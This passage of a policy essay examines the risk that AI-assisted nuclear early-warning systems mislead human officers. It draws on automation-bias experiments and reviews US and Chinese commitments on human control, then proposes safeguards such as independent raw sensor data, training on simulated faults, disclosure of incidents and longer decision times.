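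Conversation may make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a language model told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently right model 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. A conversation was also considerably more persuasive than a plain statement of the model's answer.

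Warning officers get feedback on false alarms because the predicted impact never comes. They would get much less feedback on an AI's estimate of an enemy's intentions. If the AI put the chance of an attack in a given month at 10 percent and none occurred, nobody could tell from that month alone whether the estimate had been wrong.

Pressure does not reliably stop people from following a machine's wrong advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was right. Compared with having no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Neither time pressure nor rewards for correct answers removed this pattern. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent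 but seemed to make it more severe.

In a randomized trial of a chatbot used in referrals to specialists, however, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who did not (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). The physicians who had its help were evidently not just copying its assessments, but this does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

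None of these experiments involved a real warning center, where officers consult each other and follow rehearsed procedures. But they show that expertise, general training and a formal right to overrule the machine are often not enough.

### What governments have promised

Official promises of human control mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons and the steps that carry it out. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* contains the broadest American promise. Congress added a statement of policy on human control to the defense act for fiscal year 2025; the full text is on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints American law. According to the White House, President Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on the subject when they met in Lima in November 2024.

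The most recent commitment is harder to define precisely. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, Reuters, 2026).

| Commitment | What it covers | Does it reach warning and analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Yes, where they count as critical |
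| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defense act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the need for human action to carry them out | Not explicitly |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Unclear |

The word "informing" makes the posture review's requirement unusually broad. It would plausibly cover an AI system that classified an infrared signal or summarized a warning for the president. However, the review does not define which actions are critical or what the person in the loop must be able to do. An officer who read out an AI's assessment with no way to check it would arguably satisfy the requirement. It is also unclear how far the requirement still applies, since the Trump administration has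 returned to its first-term policy.

The defense act is more specific about launch orders than about attack warnings. It would weigh against using AI to send a launch order without human action. But a false attack assessment could lead to a launch without breaching any safeguard on the list, because the president would give a genuine order and crews would carry it out.

Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes Bessent's fuller wording, that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Nuclear use would obviously count as one. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account was more general and called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine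 Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Congress may add more rules. A Senate panel approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons this year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put strong protections into the fiscal year 2027 defense act.

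These promises are worth having because they rule out the simplest disaster, in which software launches a weapon by itself, and two rivals can agree on them without revealing how their warning systems work. But nobody proposed an automatic launch in 1979, 1980 or 1983, so the promises would not have affected those alarms. Podvig makes a related objection to keeping AI out of the loop, which is that people decide on information that computers have already processed, whether or not anyone calls the software AI.

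### Giving the person a real choice

A human decision-maker needs a way to find out when the machine is wrong and enough freedom to act on that knowledge. Several safeguards could help, and they address different causes of the danger.

Raw data from independent sensors exposed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980. Access to such data is mainly a remedy for technical failures, because it limits the harm that a bad component or program can do. Adding detail to an AI's own display is a poor substitute. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants with a richer display followed correct advice more often than those with a plainer one (77 percent of the time instead of 68), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35 percent instead of 44). The richer display made them more trusting but no better at telling good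 advice from bad.

Officers also have to be able to interpret the raw data, as Petrov could after watching many test launches. It might help if they recorded their own reading of the sensors before seeing the AI's assessment, so that they could compare the two.

Podvig suggests that the checklists of 1980 might have worked better with an entry such as "I don't trust this thing". NORAD had something like this option. Brown wrote that on 6 June it immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and that no further alert actions followed. But SAC's duty controller had no equivalent, and his crews had already started their engines. This is an organizational problem, since the officers had doubts but no procedure for acting on them.

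The film experiment shows why adding the option may not be enough. With money at stake and a reminder before every question, participants refused to answer 41 percent of the time when they had no AI, but only 8 percent of the time when they could consult one, even though the AI was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues got almost the same result when the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it.

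A checklist could require the duty officer to say whether he trusts a warning, for instance by having him state whether any sensor supports it before he can raise a conference to the next level. An answer of "not trusted" should change the response, perhaps by holding the alert at its current level, switching the display to a backup and prompting a call to the sensor sites, while still allowing bomber crews to take reversible precautions. Officers would also need to know that reporting an honest doubt would not damage their careers.

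Real computer errors are too rare for crews to learn from. NORAD estimated two or three a year, so each of five crews sharing the work would have seen one about every two years. Training with simulated faults could give them much more practice. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that people should learn right away whether they were correct, and the Pakistani trial suggests that general lessons about AI's weaknesses are not enough.

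The exercises would also have to include convincing simulated attacks, or officers would learn that every strange warning is false. To avoid repeating the alarm of November 1979, the exercises would need equipment separate from the live warning system. Training addresses organizational failures, but the national leaders who most need it may be the hardest to train. The pledges all depend on their judgment, and they have far less time to practice than a duty officer.

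Incidents should be disclosed to outsiders, who can find faults that the military has missed, as the inquiries into the 1980 alarms showed. At Congress's direction, the 2022 posture review promised an independent review of American nuclear command and warning systems. If a warning system uses AI, incident reports should also go quickly to every other command that uses the same model, because the same input could mislead all of them.

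Disclosing false alarms is a remedy for organizational failures within a country. It could also reduce the structural danger between rivals, since each government would be less likely to mistake the other's reaction to a false alarm for preparation to attack. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether either country would use it to admit a fault in its nuclear warning system, since an enemy might exploit the fault.

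The posture review said the president would have "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" and, in the most plausible scenarios, time for full deliberation. It also said that the United States does not rely on launch under attack, in the American sense, and that its forces can withstand an initial strike. The US Department of Defense nevertheless kept the ability to launch under attack and rejected further reductions in missile alert levels, arguing that such reductions could make a crisis less stable.

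Giving the president more time to decide addresses the structural explanation, because only a change in military posture can provide much more of it. It also makes the other safeguards more useful. Checking raw data, questioning an AI's assessment or calling a radar site takes minutes, and a president who believes he has only three minutes may have to accept whatever is on the screen. If he is prepared to wait until after the predicted impact, he does not have to be good at detecting the machine's mistakes.
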